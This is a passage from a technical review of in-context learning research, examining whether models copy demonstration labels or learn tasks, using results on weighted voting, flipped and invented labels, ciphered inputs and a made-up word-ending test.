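Mistral kept about three-quarters of the gain when every category appeared equally often, so it must have used something other than the label counts. That could still be the label of the most similar demonstration. The comparison is cleaner for the violence reports, where the two prompts had similar numbers of demonstrations (24 and 20), than for the manifesto sentences, where they had 98 and 8.

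### Image-text models that did no better than a vote

Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, compared voting with IDEFICS, an open model with 9 billion weights that takes both images and text. They used CLIP, a program that measures the similarity of images and texts, to retrieve the demonstrations. Their vote gives each demonstration a weight that grows with its similarity S to the test input:

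answer = the label R with the largest sum of e^S over the demonstrations labelled R

In practice, this is close to a plain majority vote. For example, similarities of 0.7 and 0.9 give weights of 2.0 and 2.5, so two demonstrations with a similarity of 0.7 together outweigh one with a similarity of 0.9.

The table shows accuracy in percent with 16 demonstrations. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of 100 kinds of things, ImageNet contains photographs of 1,000 kinds, and Rendered SST-2 contains pictures of sentences from film reviews.

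| Dataset | Model, random demonstrations | Model, retrieved demonstrations | Vote, retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 49.7 | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet | 23.9 | 75.2 | 79.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 52.0 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| Rendered SST-2 | 57.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

Retrieval improved the model's accuracy on all four datasets, but the model beat the vote only on Hateful Memes, by one point. It did worse on the other three, though by only 0.2 points on Rendered SST-2. Voting was much less useful for most open-ended tasks. On VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, the model scored 56.3 and the vote scored 43.1.

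Bertini Baldassini and colleagues then kept the retrieved labels but paired them with random images. IDEFICS still scored 72.1% on CIFAR-100 and 71.8% on ImageNet. The prompts no longer contained similar images for the model to find, so nearly all the benefit of retrieval on these two datasets came from the labels. On Rendered SST-2, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 68.1%, so the images mattered there.

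They also chose demonstrations whose answers were similar to the correct answer. On a two-label task, this selects demonstrations with the correct label. IDEFICS scored 100% on two such tasks, Hateful Memes and Rendered SST-2, as a model that only copied labels would. Its low scores with random demonstrations make it very unlikely that it was classifying the images unaided. The same selection gave 99.6% on ImageNet and 92.0% on CIFAR-100, but it evidently didn't help on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, where the model scored 35.1% with these demonstrations and 36.4% with none.

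Retrieving equally many demonstrations from each class reduced the benefit of retrieval but did not remove it. Averaged over the two binary-label datasets and four prompt lengths, ordinary retrieval raised accuracy by about 17 points over random selection, while balanced retrieval raised it by about 10. But balancing the labels also replaces some of the most similar demonstrations with less similar ones, which might account for part of the difference.

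The most similar demonstration normally came last, so a model that copied the last label would appear to copy the most similar demonstration's label. When Bertini Baldassini and colleagues reversed the order, accuracy on Rendered SST-2 fell from 82.8% to 67.7% with 16 demonstrations, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by less than two points. In captioning and question answering, the model also repeated answers from recent demonstrations more often than answers from the most similar ones.

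### A newer model that beats the vote

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *TaskVICL* with Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer image-text model with about 4 billion weights. Their retrieval method selects four demonstrations by comparing the model's internal states, recorded just before it answers.

One of their datasets, NICO++, has two questions about each photograph: which of 60 objects it shows, and which of six settings, such as grass or water, it was taken in. On the object question, the vote scored 93.15% and the model 94.54%. On the setting question, the vote scored 62.59% and the model 63.70%.

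These gaps are small, amounting to 15 and 12 extra correct answers on 1,080 photographs. The model did better on each of five other datasets, by an average of 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model uses more than the majority label, for example when the retrieved labels disagree.

The gap was much larger when retrieval was poorer. The table shows average accuracy on those five datasets.

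| How the demonstrations were retrieved | Vote | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Small version of CLIP | 58.8% | 75.1% |
| Large version of CLIP | 73.5% | 80.8% |
| The model's own internal states | 81.1% | 83.5% |

The best retrieval method already uses the model's processing of the image, which improves the vote and leaves the model far fewer errors to correct than with the small version of CLIP. The small gap with this method therefore doesn't mean that the model adds nothing of its own.

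On photographs, IDEFICS did worse than voting, even though CLIP had retrieved its demonstrations too. Qwen3-VL-4B is a newer model, but its prompts also listed the permitted labels, and the scoring allowed no other answers. IDEFICS had neither advantage, so we can't attribute the reversal to better models alone.

Beating the vote doesn't prove that a model learned a rule, either. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged about 55% on the five datasets with no demonstrations, so it could beat the vote by combining copied labels with what it already knew.

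Another experiment shows how strongly the labels affected the model's answers. Without demonstrations, the model misidentified 3,640 of 5,794 birds. Wang and colleagues retrieved four labelled photographs for each bird and changed only the labels. The model correctly identified 4.6% of the 3,640 birds when the labels were its own guesses, and 74.9% when they were the correct species. The demonstrations often showed the same species as the test photograph, and in those cases the model only had to copy the correct name.

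Repeating the label of the most similar demonstration could count as copying or learning, depending partly on how those terms are defined. A person who sees a labelled photograph of an unfamiliar bird and then recognises another bird of the same species has learned something, even though they answer by repeating the label.

### The same behaviour under two names

*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) counts following the most similar demonstration as in-context learning, whereas Lyu and colleagues called it copying. The paper studies models fine-tuned (trained further) on prompts that contain demonstrations. Its main task is translation from English, so the "label" of each sentence is its translation.

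They used three probes, which are tests repeated during training:

- **In-weights learning** compares the model's translation after random demonstrations with its translation after none. A high similarity suggests that the model relies on its weights.
- **In-context learning** adds a paraphrase of the test sentence with the correct translation to a set of random demonstrations. The score measures how closely the output resembles the translations in the prompt, with more weight on those whose source sentences are similar to the test sentence.
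- **Blind copying** uses the same demonstrations but shuffles the translations so that none belongs to its sentence. The score measures how closely the output resembles any translation except the one now attached to the paraphrase.

In the shuffled prompt, the paraphrase is paired with the translation of an unrelated sentence. Malu and colleagues describe a model that outputs this wrong translation as doing "pure ICL" (in-context learning), because its output depends on the similarity of the inputs. For them, blind copying means repeating a translation regardless of similarity.

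When the models were trained with random demonstrations, their in-context score fell steadily, and they gained little from relevant examples later. Models trained with similar demonstrations could still use relevant examples, but they relied less on their weights and had higher copying scores. Training with a mixture of random and similar demonstrations preserved both in-context and in-weights learning without the extra copying.

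The in-context probe has the same weakness as the correct-label row in Lyu and colleagues' test. The paraphrase is paired with the correct translation, so a model that translates well without using the demonstrations will also score highly. The blind-copying probe has a similar problem because the shuffled prompt still contains the correct translation, next to the wrong sentence. A model that translates well on its own can produce something close to that translation and appear to be copying. Malu and colleagues treat this probe as a stress test, since shuffled translations don't occur in training or normal use. They did not test classification, so their results may not carry over to film reviews or news topics.

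### Is a weighted vote a form of learning?

Statisticians have long used a method called kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging known values and giving more weight to similar cases. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proposed that language models do something similar with demonstrations:

ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

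Here x is the test input, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of each demonstration, and K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. If we write "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0, ŷ is the share of the vote for "positive".

Suppose a prompt has one positive demonstration with a similarity of 0.8 to the test input and two negative ones with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. The positive demonstration's share of the total similarity is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4), or 47%, so the answer is "negative". Squaring the similarities gives the closest demonstration more influence, which raises its share to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.25 + 0.16), or 61%, and changes the answer to "positive".

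| Weight given to each demonstration | Share for "positive" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | negative |
| Similarity | 47% | negative |
| Similarity squared | 61% | positive |
| Similarity to the fifth power | 89% | positive |

Majority-label copying and nearest-label copying are the two extremes of a weighted vote over the demonstration labels. If all demonstrations have equal weight, the result is the most common label. As more of the weight goes to the nearest demonstration, the result approaches that demonstration's label.

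The pattern that Kossen and colleagues found is evidence against a strict nearest-neighbour predictor, but not against weighted voting, which can also produce it. Suppose an exact copy of the test input has a weight of 1 and each of nine other demonstrations has a weight of 0.4. The others outvote the copy if at least six of them have the opposite label, which happens about 25% of the time if their labels are random. If there are four copies, their combined weight is 4, and the remaining six demonstrations cannot outvote them because their combined weight is only 2.4.

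Han and colleagues proved that Bayesian predictions come close to kernel regression as the number of demonstrations grows, under assumptions about the training text similar to those in the Bayesian theory of Xie and colleagues. The remaining error depends on how much the task's text differs from the training text.

They also looked for signs of this method in GPT-J. They averaged the demonstration labels using the weights that individual attention heads gave to each demonstration. The result matched the model's answer on up to 89.2% of film reviews, depending on the head. GPT-J was right on 89.6% of reviews and the weighted averages on up to 86.4%, so the two would agree on about 79% even if their errors were unrelated. The 89.2% match is higher than that, but it comes from the best of many heads.

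Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't explain why the order of demonstrations matters or why random labels often do little harm. It also can't explain an answer that appears nowhere in the demonstrations, because a weighted vote gives that label no votes. ChatGPT gave such answers when it correctly labeled film reviews after demonstrations that all came from the other class.

We have good reason to call a weighted vote learning. It depends on which input has which label, it works with labels the model has never seen used that way, and it generally improves with more examples. Kernel regression is an established learning method, and *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it as one, although its kernel compares whole prompts rather than single demonstrations. The vote meets the definition of task learning used here if we accept "similar inputs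 get similar labels" as a rule taken from the demonstrations.

One argument against calling the vote learning is that it doesn't involve finding out what the labels depend on. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues take this view, writing that their model exploits the distribution of answers "rather than actually learning". The demonstrations supply the labels, but the measure of similarity was fixed beforehand and may be mostly responsible for the correct answers. If it already groups reviews by sentiment, even one example of each label can be enough to classify the rest.

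The most important question is whether the demonstrations can change which inputs the model treats as similar. Suppose the labels "A" and "B" depend on whether a film review mentions the cast. A vote among demonstrations with similar sentiment would label a warm review based on other warm reviews, and would do no better than chance if half of those mention the cast. A model that learned the rule would match a warm review that mentions the cast with a hostile one that also mentions it.

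## What do shuffled, flipped and invented labels show?

Researchers can also test for copying by changing only the labels in the demonstrations. They can shuffle the labels among the texts, flip each label to its opposite, or replace the labels with invented words.

### One prompt with four sets of labels

The table shows a made-up prompt with six film reviews as demonstrations. The test input is "A tense thriller with a superb lead", and its gold label is "positive". The second demonstration is the most similar to the test input. The last four rows give the answer each rule predicts.

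| Demonstration or rule | Standard | Shuffled | Flipped | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The songs are dull and the ending is worse. | negative | positive | positive | dax |
| A gripping thriller with a superb lead. | positive | negative | negative | blick |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | negative | positive | dax |
| Charming from start to finish. | positive | positive | negative | blick |
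| The script is lazy and the acting is wooden. | negative | negative | positive | dax |
| Loud, long and pointless. | negative | negative | positive | dax |
| Majority-label copying | negative | negative | positive | dax |
| Nearest-label copying | positive | negative | negative | blick |
| Task recognition | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| Task learning | positive | no clear answer | negative | blick |

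With standard labels, nearest-label copying, task recognition and task learning all give the same answer. Shuffling separates task recognition from both kinds of copying, but the two kinds of copying give the same answer as each other. With flipped labels, majority-label copying and task recognition give one answer, while nearest-label copying and task learning give the other. With invented labels, task recognition identifies the review as favourable but not which word means "favourable". Nearest-label copying and task learning still give the same answer.

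The two rules in that last tie are the hardest to tell apart, because they give the same answer whenever similar reviews have the same label. Only shuffling separates them here, and it does so by removing any relationship between reviews and labels that the model could learn.

Invented labels have one advantage over same-class and other-class tests, where a model can often answer correctly from its training alone. Nothing in training links "blick" to praise, so a model that reliably answers "blick" for favourable reviews must have got the link from the prompt. Only choosing the right invented word counts as evidence, though, because Liu found that models also repeat nonsense labels when there is no rule to learn.

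### Random labels

Min and colleagues drew each demonstration's label at random. They tested six models with up to 175 billion weights, scored each in two ways, and used 16 demonstrations and up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

With random labels, a model that copied the nearest label would have scored at chance, so this kind of copying cannot explain scores that stayed well above chance. However, some of the models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. Random labels are also right half the time on a two-label task. When every label was wrong, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10%.

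Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that such averages hide large differences between tasks. They varied the share s of correct labels on 17 datasets and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁s

In their own set-up, the slope β₁ was 0.309 overall, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones lowered accuracy by about 31 points. The slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset.

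On a two-label task, the accuracy of a model that followed the demonstration labels completely would fall from a to 1 − a when all of them were wrong, a slope of 2a − 1. At 90% accuracy the slope would be 0.8, so the hate speech result is about as steep as complete label-following would produce. But we can't tell from this result which rule the model followed. If one class is much rarer than the other, making every label wrong also makes the rare label the majority, so copying the majority label could cause a similar fall.

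Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring method. Yoo and colleagues found that channel inference is less sensitive to wrong labels. Lyu and colleagues used channel inference, and it was one of the two methods Min and colleagues used.

Pan and colleagues found that as models grew, accuracy rose with correct labels but stayed about the same with random ones. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Pan and colleagues attribute this to task recognition. Kossen and colleagues note that Min and colleagues used only 16 demonstrations, tested mostly small models and did not measure confidence. When Kossen and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B, random labels lowered the probability it gave to the correct label on all nine datasets.

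### Flipped labels and model size

When the demonstration labels in a two-label task are flipped, accuracy below 50% means that the model mostly follows the demonstrations. Wei and colleagues (2023) used 16 demonstrations per class in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. Flipping the labels reduced the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell only to about 50%.

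A simple calculation makes such scores easier to compare. Suppose a model follows the flipped labels on a share f of the inputs and its own knowledge on the rest, and can tell the two classes apart with accuracy a in both cases. Then:

accuracy with flipped labels = (1 − f)a + f(1 − a)

f = (a − accuracy with flipped labels) / (2a − 1)

For text-davinci-002, f is about 84%. This share includes any nearest-label copying, because a copier would also give the flipped answer.

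A model with a low f may still be able to learn from demonstrations. With flipped labels, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google base model, fell to 31% in one case, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. But Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning a mapping from the prompt, but less likely to follow one that contradicted the usual meaning of the words. Flan-PaLM's failure to follow flipped labels therefore seems to come from a strong prior.

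Further training can weaken that prior. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained instruction-tuned models on tasks with arbitrary labels. On some datasets, the models could then follow flipped labels, although this training had included no flipped labels.

Kossen and colleagues found a more gradual pattern than Wei and colleagues, who had concluded that small models don't change their answers when labels are flipped. The models they tested learned flipped labels to some extent, but remained less confident than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped helping. They learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" faster than flipped ones but more slowly than ordinary ones. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped only at first.

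Later studies also found that model size matters. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that flipped labels affected larger models more, both with and without instruction tuning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao, 2026) studied one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights and separated the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of the words' ordinary meaning.

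### Can small models follow inverted labels?

Krishna Kumar (2025) concluded in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that small models cannot learn flipped labels from demonstrations. The study gave eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, up to eight demonstrations with inverted labels. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

This rate is zero by definition because it counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted label, which always differ. A model that followed the inverted labels perfectly would also have a rate of zero.

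The accuracy figures are more useful. Krishna Kumar excluded unrecognised answers, so on a two-label task every answer that doesn't match the true label matches the inverted one. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 film reviews and the share f calculated above.

| Model | Eight correct labels | One inverted label | Eight inverted labels | Share f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9% | 78.5% | 37.4% | 65% |
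| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 86.6% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7% | 76.1% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 87.3% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 63.0% | 35% |

The base Llama model gave the inverted label for almost 63% of reviews, so at least one small model mostly followed the demonstrations. Accuracy also fell in all eight models when the number of inverted demonstrations rose from four to eight, which suggests that more demonstrations would have had a larger effect.

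The prompt may also have made the models less likely to follow the inverted labels. It still included the instruction to classify the sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", with no mention that the labels had switched meanings. A model that obeyed this instruction would answer "POS" for a good review whatever the demonstrations showed. This could help explain why the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B followed the inverted labels less than the base version did.

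The hate speech results also suggest that a model's prior affects whether it follows inverted labels. With eight inverted demonstrations, base Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-1B all scored between 34% and 37%, so they mostly gave the inverted label. All three had scored below 50% with no demonstrations, so the inverted labels had no strong tendency towards the correct ones to overcome.

News topics provide better evidence of a failure to learn. Krishna Kumar shifted the four labels by one, so that world news was labelled "sports", sports was labelled "business", and so on. After eight such demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true topic 43.9% of the time, the demonstrated label only 20.8%, and neither in the remaining 35%. The model had partly stopped using the usual labels without adopting the new ones, though eight demonstrations are few for learning four changes.

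Other recent results are mixed. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including those with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, could learn flipped labels on tasks that required understanding a text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. The task also matters. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "Yes" and "No" in a task that involved judging whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Prompting alone did very badly, while fine-tuning did much better.

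Some newer models still learn more easily when labels keep their usual meanings. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) applied one of the two disturbances to models' activations and used demonstrations to teach the models to name it. Models could learn with the two names swapped, but they learned less well or more slowly than with the correct names. The advantage of correct names was clear in Qwen3-32B and much weaker in Gemma4-31B. No published study appears to have tested flipped labels on the leading models of late 2026.

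### What success with invented labels can mean

Invented labels largely avoid the conflict with word meanings. Pan and colleagues removed the instruction and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. Even these weren't entirely neutral, since "0" was associated with "negative", so the researchers reassigned them for every prompt. The largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with ordinary labels. Smaller models gained little from extra demonstrations.

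Success also depended on the task. Wei and colleagues found that even small models could classify film reviews using the labels "foo" and "bar". On RTE, the sentence-inference task, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, and only the 540-billion-weight model scored well above it.

Kossen and colleagues used a task that could not have appeared in training. They collected private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who had written each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing. The models may have known something about writing styles in general, but they could only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt.

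These results rule out task recognition alone as an explanation, because the models had to learn which label belonged to which class, but they don't rule out nearest-label copying. A message about football may resemble an earlier message about football by the same person, and copying that message's label would then give the right answer, whatever the labels are.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the model has learned something new whenever it succeeds. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* argues that if demonstrations change a model's behaviour, the model already had the underlying ability but didn't use it by default. That is reasonable for the ability to recognise a favourable review, but the model must learn from the demonstrations that favourable reviews are labelled "blick".

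### Copying the last label in image-text models

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) used standard, shuffled and invented labels to test eleven open models that take images and text. Each task had four classes, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-4 photographs without demonstrations and with them, using 16 for the two Qwen2-VL models and 8 for the others.

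| Model | Ordinary labels | Invented labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |

Testing with only one kind of label isn't enough, as SmolVLM-2B's results show. Its accuracy stayed fairly high with ordinary labels, but it learned almost nothing from invented ones, so it probably relied on what it had learned before seeing the examples. The two larger Qwen models did well with both kinds.

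Qwen2-VL-2B lost half its accuracy even though every demonstration had the correct label. To find out why, Rostami measured the copy rate, the share of answers that match the label of the last demonstration. With one demonstration, the copy rate was 83% and accuracy fell to 43%. With more demonstrations, the copy rate dropped to 35–42% and accuracy was 44–61%.

A copy rate needs a baseline. With four equally common classes, the last demonstration has the test image's correct label 25% of the time, so even a perfect classifier would have a copy rate of 25%. Suppose a model copies the last label on a share c of the images and classifies the rest with accuracy a, matching the last label on those only by chance. Then:

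copy rate = c + (1 − c)/4

accuracy = c/4 + (1 − c)a

A copy rate of 83% means that c is about 77%. If the model kept its original accuracy of 94% when it didn't copy, it would score 41%, close to the 43% that Rostami measured. Copying can therefore explain the drop after one demonstration. But the prompt had only one demonstration, so the result doesn't show which label the model would copy from a longer prompt.

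Rostami attributes almost all of the lost accuracy to copying the last label, but the later figures don't support this. Copy rates of 35% to 42% put c between 13% and 23%, which would leave accuracy at 78% to 85%, and the measured accuracy was at least 17 points lower. The model may have copied other labels in the prompt, or the extra images may have made it worse at classifying.

Shuffling the labels can't by itself show whether a model copies them or learns the task. Qwen2-VL-2B scored about the same with shuffled labels as with correct ones, and Rostami concludes that it ignored the demonstrations' content and relied on its prior. Yet the same model scored 94% when it had only its prior to rely on. Copying the last label would also produce equal scores, because that label is right 25% of the time whether or not the labels are shuffled. Shuffling also requires at least two demonstrations.

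Rostami also tested four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. All four learned invented labels, scoring between 50% and 89% after eight demonstrations. But with ordinary labels, Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% after four demonstrations, then partly recovered. Copying the last label would have scored about 25%, so copying alone can't explain the drop. The 12% comes from a single run with at most 40 images. For the invented labels, Rostami used a stricter prompt that asked for a one-word answer, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

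### Changing the inputs instead

A model can still read the inputs when the labels are invented, so it can recognise film reviews and guess that the labels represent sentiment. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the ordinary labels and disguises the inputs.

Fang and colleagues replaced some of the words or word pieces in the model's vocabulary with others of similar frequency. In the reversible version, each one always had the same replacement, so "love" might become "today" throughout the prompt. In the irreversible version, each occurrence had a new random replacement, which left no pattern to learn. Both versions replaced the same part of the vocabulary, and Fang and colleagues treat the difference in accuracy between them as a measure of task learning.

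The table shows accuracy in percent with 20 demonstrations, first for the irreversible version and then for the reversible one. SST-2 and Amazon are sentiment tasks. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the best ending to a passage, and in WinoGrande, it identifies what a pronoun refers to.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
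| Amazon | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

All four models did better with the reversible version on both sentiment tasks, but most of the differences on the other two tasks were small. For Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews, the gap grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 with 50. The gap was no larger in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama, whereas the earlier results with invented labels improved with model size.

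The gap shows that the models used consistent patterns in the prompt, but they didn't necessarily work out the cipher. If "today" keeps appearing in reviews labelled "positive", a model can link it to that label without discovering that it stands for "love", and this would still count as task learning.

Nearest-label copying could also produce part of the gap. The reversible cipher turns "love" into "today" in every review, so two reviews that shared the word still resemble each other, but the irreversible cipher destroys that resemblance. Fang and colleagues also favoured demonstrations that shared disguised words with the test input, to give the model a chance to learn the replacements. This made it more likely that a model could find a similar review and copy its label.

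## Can copying and rule-following be made to predict different answers?

A model that copies the label of a similar review will often be right, but not if the correct answer appears in none of the demonstrations. Demonstrations drawn only from other classes leave out the correct label, but the model then has to know the missing word from its training. A better test gives the model everything it needs to construct the answer without showing the answer itself, and is designed so that copying produces one particular wrong answer.

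### A made-up language with one form missing

Yang and colleagues built such a test from invented words with endings, in the tradition of Jean Berko's 1958 study of how children learn English grammar. The table shows one of their examples.

| | No number | "one" | "many" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No size | – | fen-um | pab-nak |
| "small" | dap-il | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| "big" | trum-or | zud-or-um | wug-? |

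The prompt gives each form on its own line, such as "big one zud = zud-or-um", and ends with "big many wug =". The ending for "big" is -or, the ending for "many" is -nak, and the size ending comes first, so the rule gives "wug-or-nak". Copying both endings from the "zud" example, which is also "big", gives "wug-or-um".

The full prompts contain two examples of each form, in random order. Every prompt has new words, new endings and a new missing combination, so a model can't have memorised the answer in training.

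Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied form) / (p(copied form) + p(correct form))

If a model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 6% and "wug-or-nak" 2%, P(copy) is 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the two forms are equally likely. The measure leaves out the other 92% of the probability, so a model can have a high P(copy) and still rarely write the copied form.

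A high P(copy) also doesn't prove that the model copied from "zud". The ending -um appears in three of the seven forms above and -nak in only two, so a preference for common endings would raise P(copy) too. The model could also copy the endings of "small many vok", which has as much in common with the test word as "big one zud" does. That would give "wug-il-nak", which P(copy) doesn't count.

A second measure is therefore how often the correct form is the most probable of the four combinations of endings. Guessing would score 25%, and a model that always copied a complete pair of endings would score 0%.

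### Results for 17 models

P(copy) was at least 0.70 for six of the 17 models, at most 0.30 for eight, and between those values for three. The table shows eight of the 17 models. Its last four columns show what the models wrote when they had no list of candidates.

| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Wrote correct form | Wrote copied form | Wrote another shown combination | Wrote only one ending |
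|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 7% | 18% | 75% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% | 16% | 33% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% | 3% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% | 3% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

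Size alone doesn't determine the result, since Pythia-12B favored the copied form and Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, favored the correct one. But size matters within some families. In Qwen2.5, P(copy) fell from 0.86 to 0.49, then 0.10, then 0.02 as the models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, but in Pythia it stayed between 0.73 and 0.91 at every size.

None of the six high-scoring models wrote the copied form even half the time. Pythia-410M had the highest P(copy) but wrote the copied form on only 13% of prompts. It wrote another combination from the prompt more often than that, and stopped after one ending more often still. Its P(copy) is good evidence that it prefers the wrong form of the two, but doesn't reliably indicate how often it copies.

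### What the models read in the prompt

Yang and colleagues tested which part of the prompt determines the answer by blocking the model's attention to particular words. The words stay in the prompt, but the position that produces the answer can no longer attend to them directly.

With the full prompt, Pythia-2.8B typically favoured the copied form by about 8 to 1. When the second ending of the closest example (the -um in "zud-or-um") was hidden, it favoured the correct form by about 13 to 1. Qwen3-8B favoured the correct form by thousands to one with the full prompt, but when the word for the requested number ("many") was hidden, it favoured the copied form by between 4 and 5 to 1.

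The Qwen result is expected of any model that uses the question, because without "many" the model cannot directly determine which ending to choose. The Pythia result is more informative, but blocking the closest ending also leaves fewer -um endings in the model's input, so the change could partly reflect a preference for common endings.

The requested number also affected the Pythia models' answers. Blocking it had about half as much effect as blocking the closest ending. Yang and colleagues then used activation patching to replace the internal state at the word for the requested number with the state from a prompt that asked for the other number. The Pythia models wrote the newly requested combination 59% to 69% of the time when it was already in the prompt, but at most 8% of the time when it was missing. Qwen3-8B wrote the missing combination 91% of the time. So the Pythia models could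 use the request to choose among forms they had seen, but could rarely build a new one.

### When the preference changes during training

OLMo-2-7B's published training snapshots show when each part of the skill appears. Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds in the table, and the times are mostly estimates from fitted curves.

| What the model does | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word at the start of its answer (85% of the time) | 11 billion |
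| Gives the right ending for the first feature, such as size (70%) | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt shows (50%) | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second feature, such as number (70%) | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested value than on the closest ending | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the missing form first more often than chance (25%) | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing form without candidates (15%) | 3.6 trillion |

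About a trillion tokens before its accuracy reached chance, the model's answers began to depend mainly on the question. On a new set of prompts, accuracy reached chance even later, at about 1.8 trillion tokens. Someone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the earlier change.

Reaching chance is an improvement here, because a model that copies scores far below 25%. How late the last two skills appeared also depends on the thresholds, which differ from row to row.

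Yang and colleagues followed 17 training runs. Seven ended above chance, and in each of these the requested value first had the larger effect before or when accuracy passed chance. In the other ten, its effect never stayed larger. The order is less clear in some of the successful runs. In an older OLMo run, for example, the balance between the two effects stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion tokens, well after accuracy had begun to rise.

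The order also depends on the task and the kind of training. When the prompts used short codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy and its dependence on the requested value changed at about the same time. When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, accuracy rose above chance within 20 steps, at the same time as the change in control or slightly before it. So a model doesn't have to spend a long time following the question but getting the answer wrong.

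The Pythia models might have done so badly because they had too little training. Their training ended at about 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2-7B needed to make the switch. But more data isn't always enough, because OLMoE, another open model, never made the switch in 5 trillion tokens.

### Training models to construct the missing form

Yang and colleagues then tried to produce the change deliberately. They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on a billion tokens of ordinary text, with 3% replaced by artificial documents. Each document contained definitions of some endings, requests for combinations, and the answers. The words and endings differed from those in the test.

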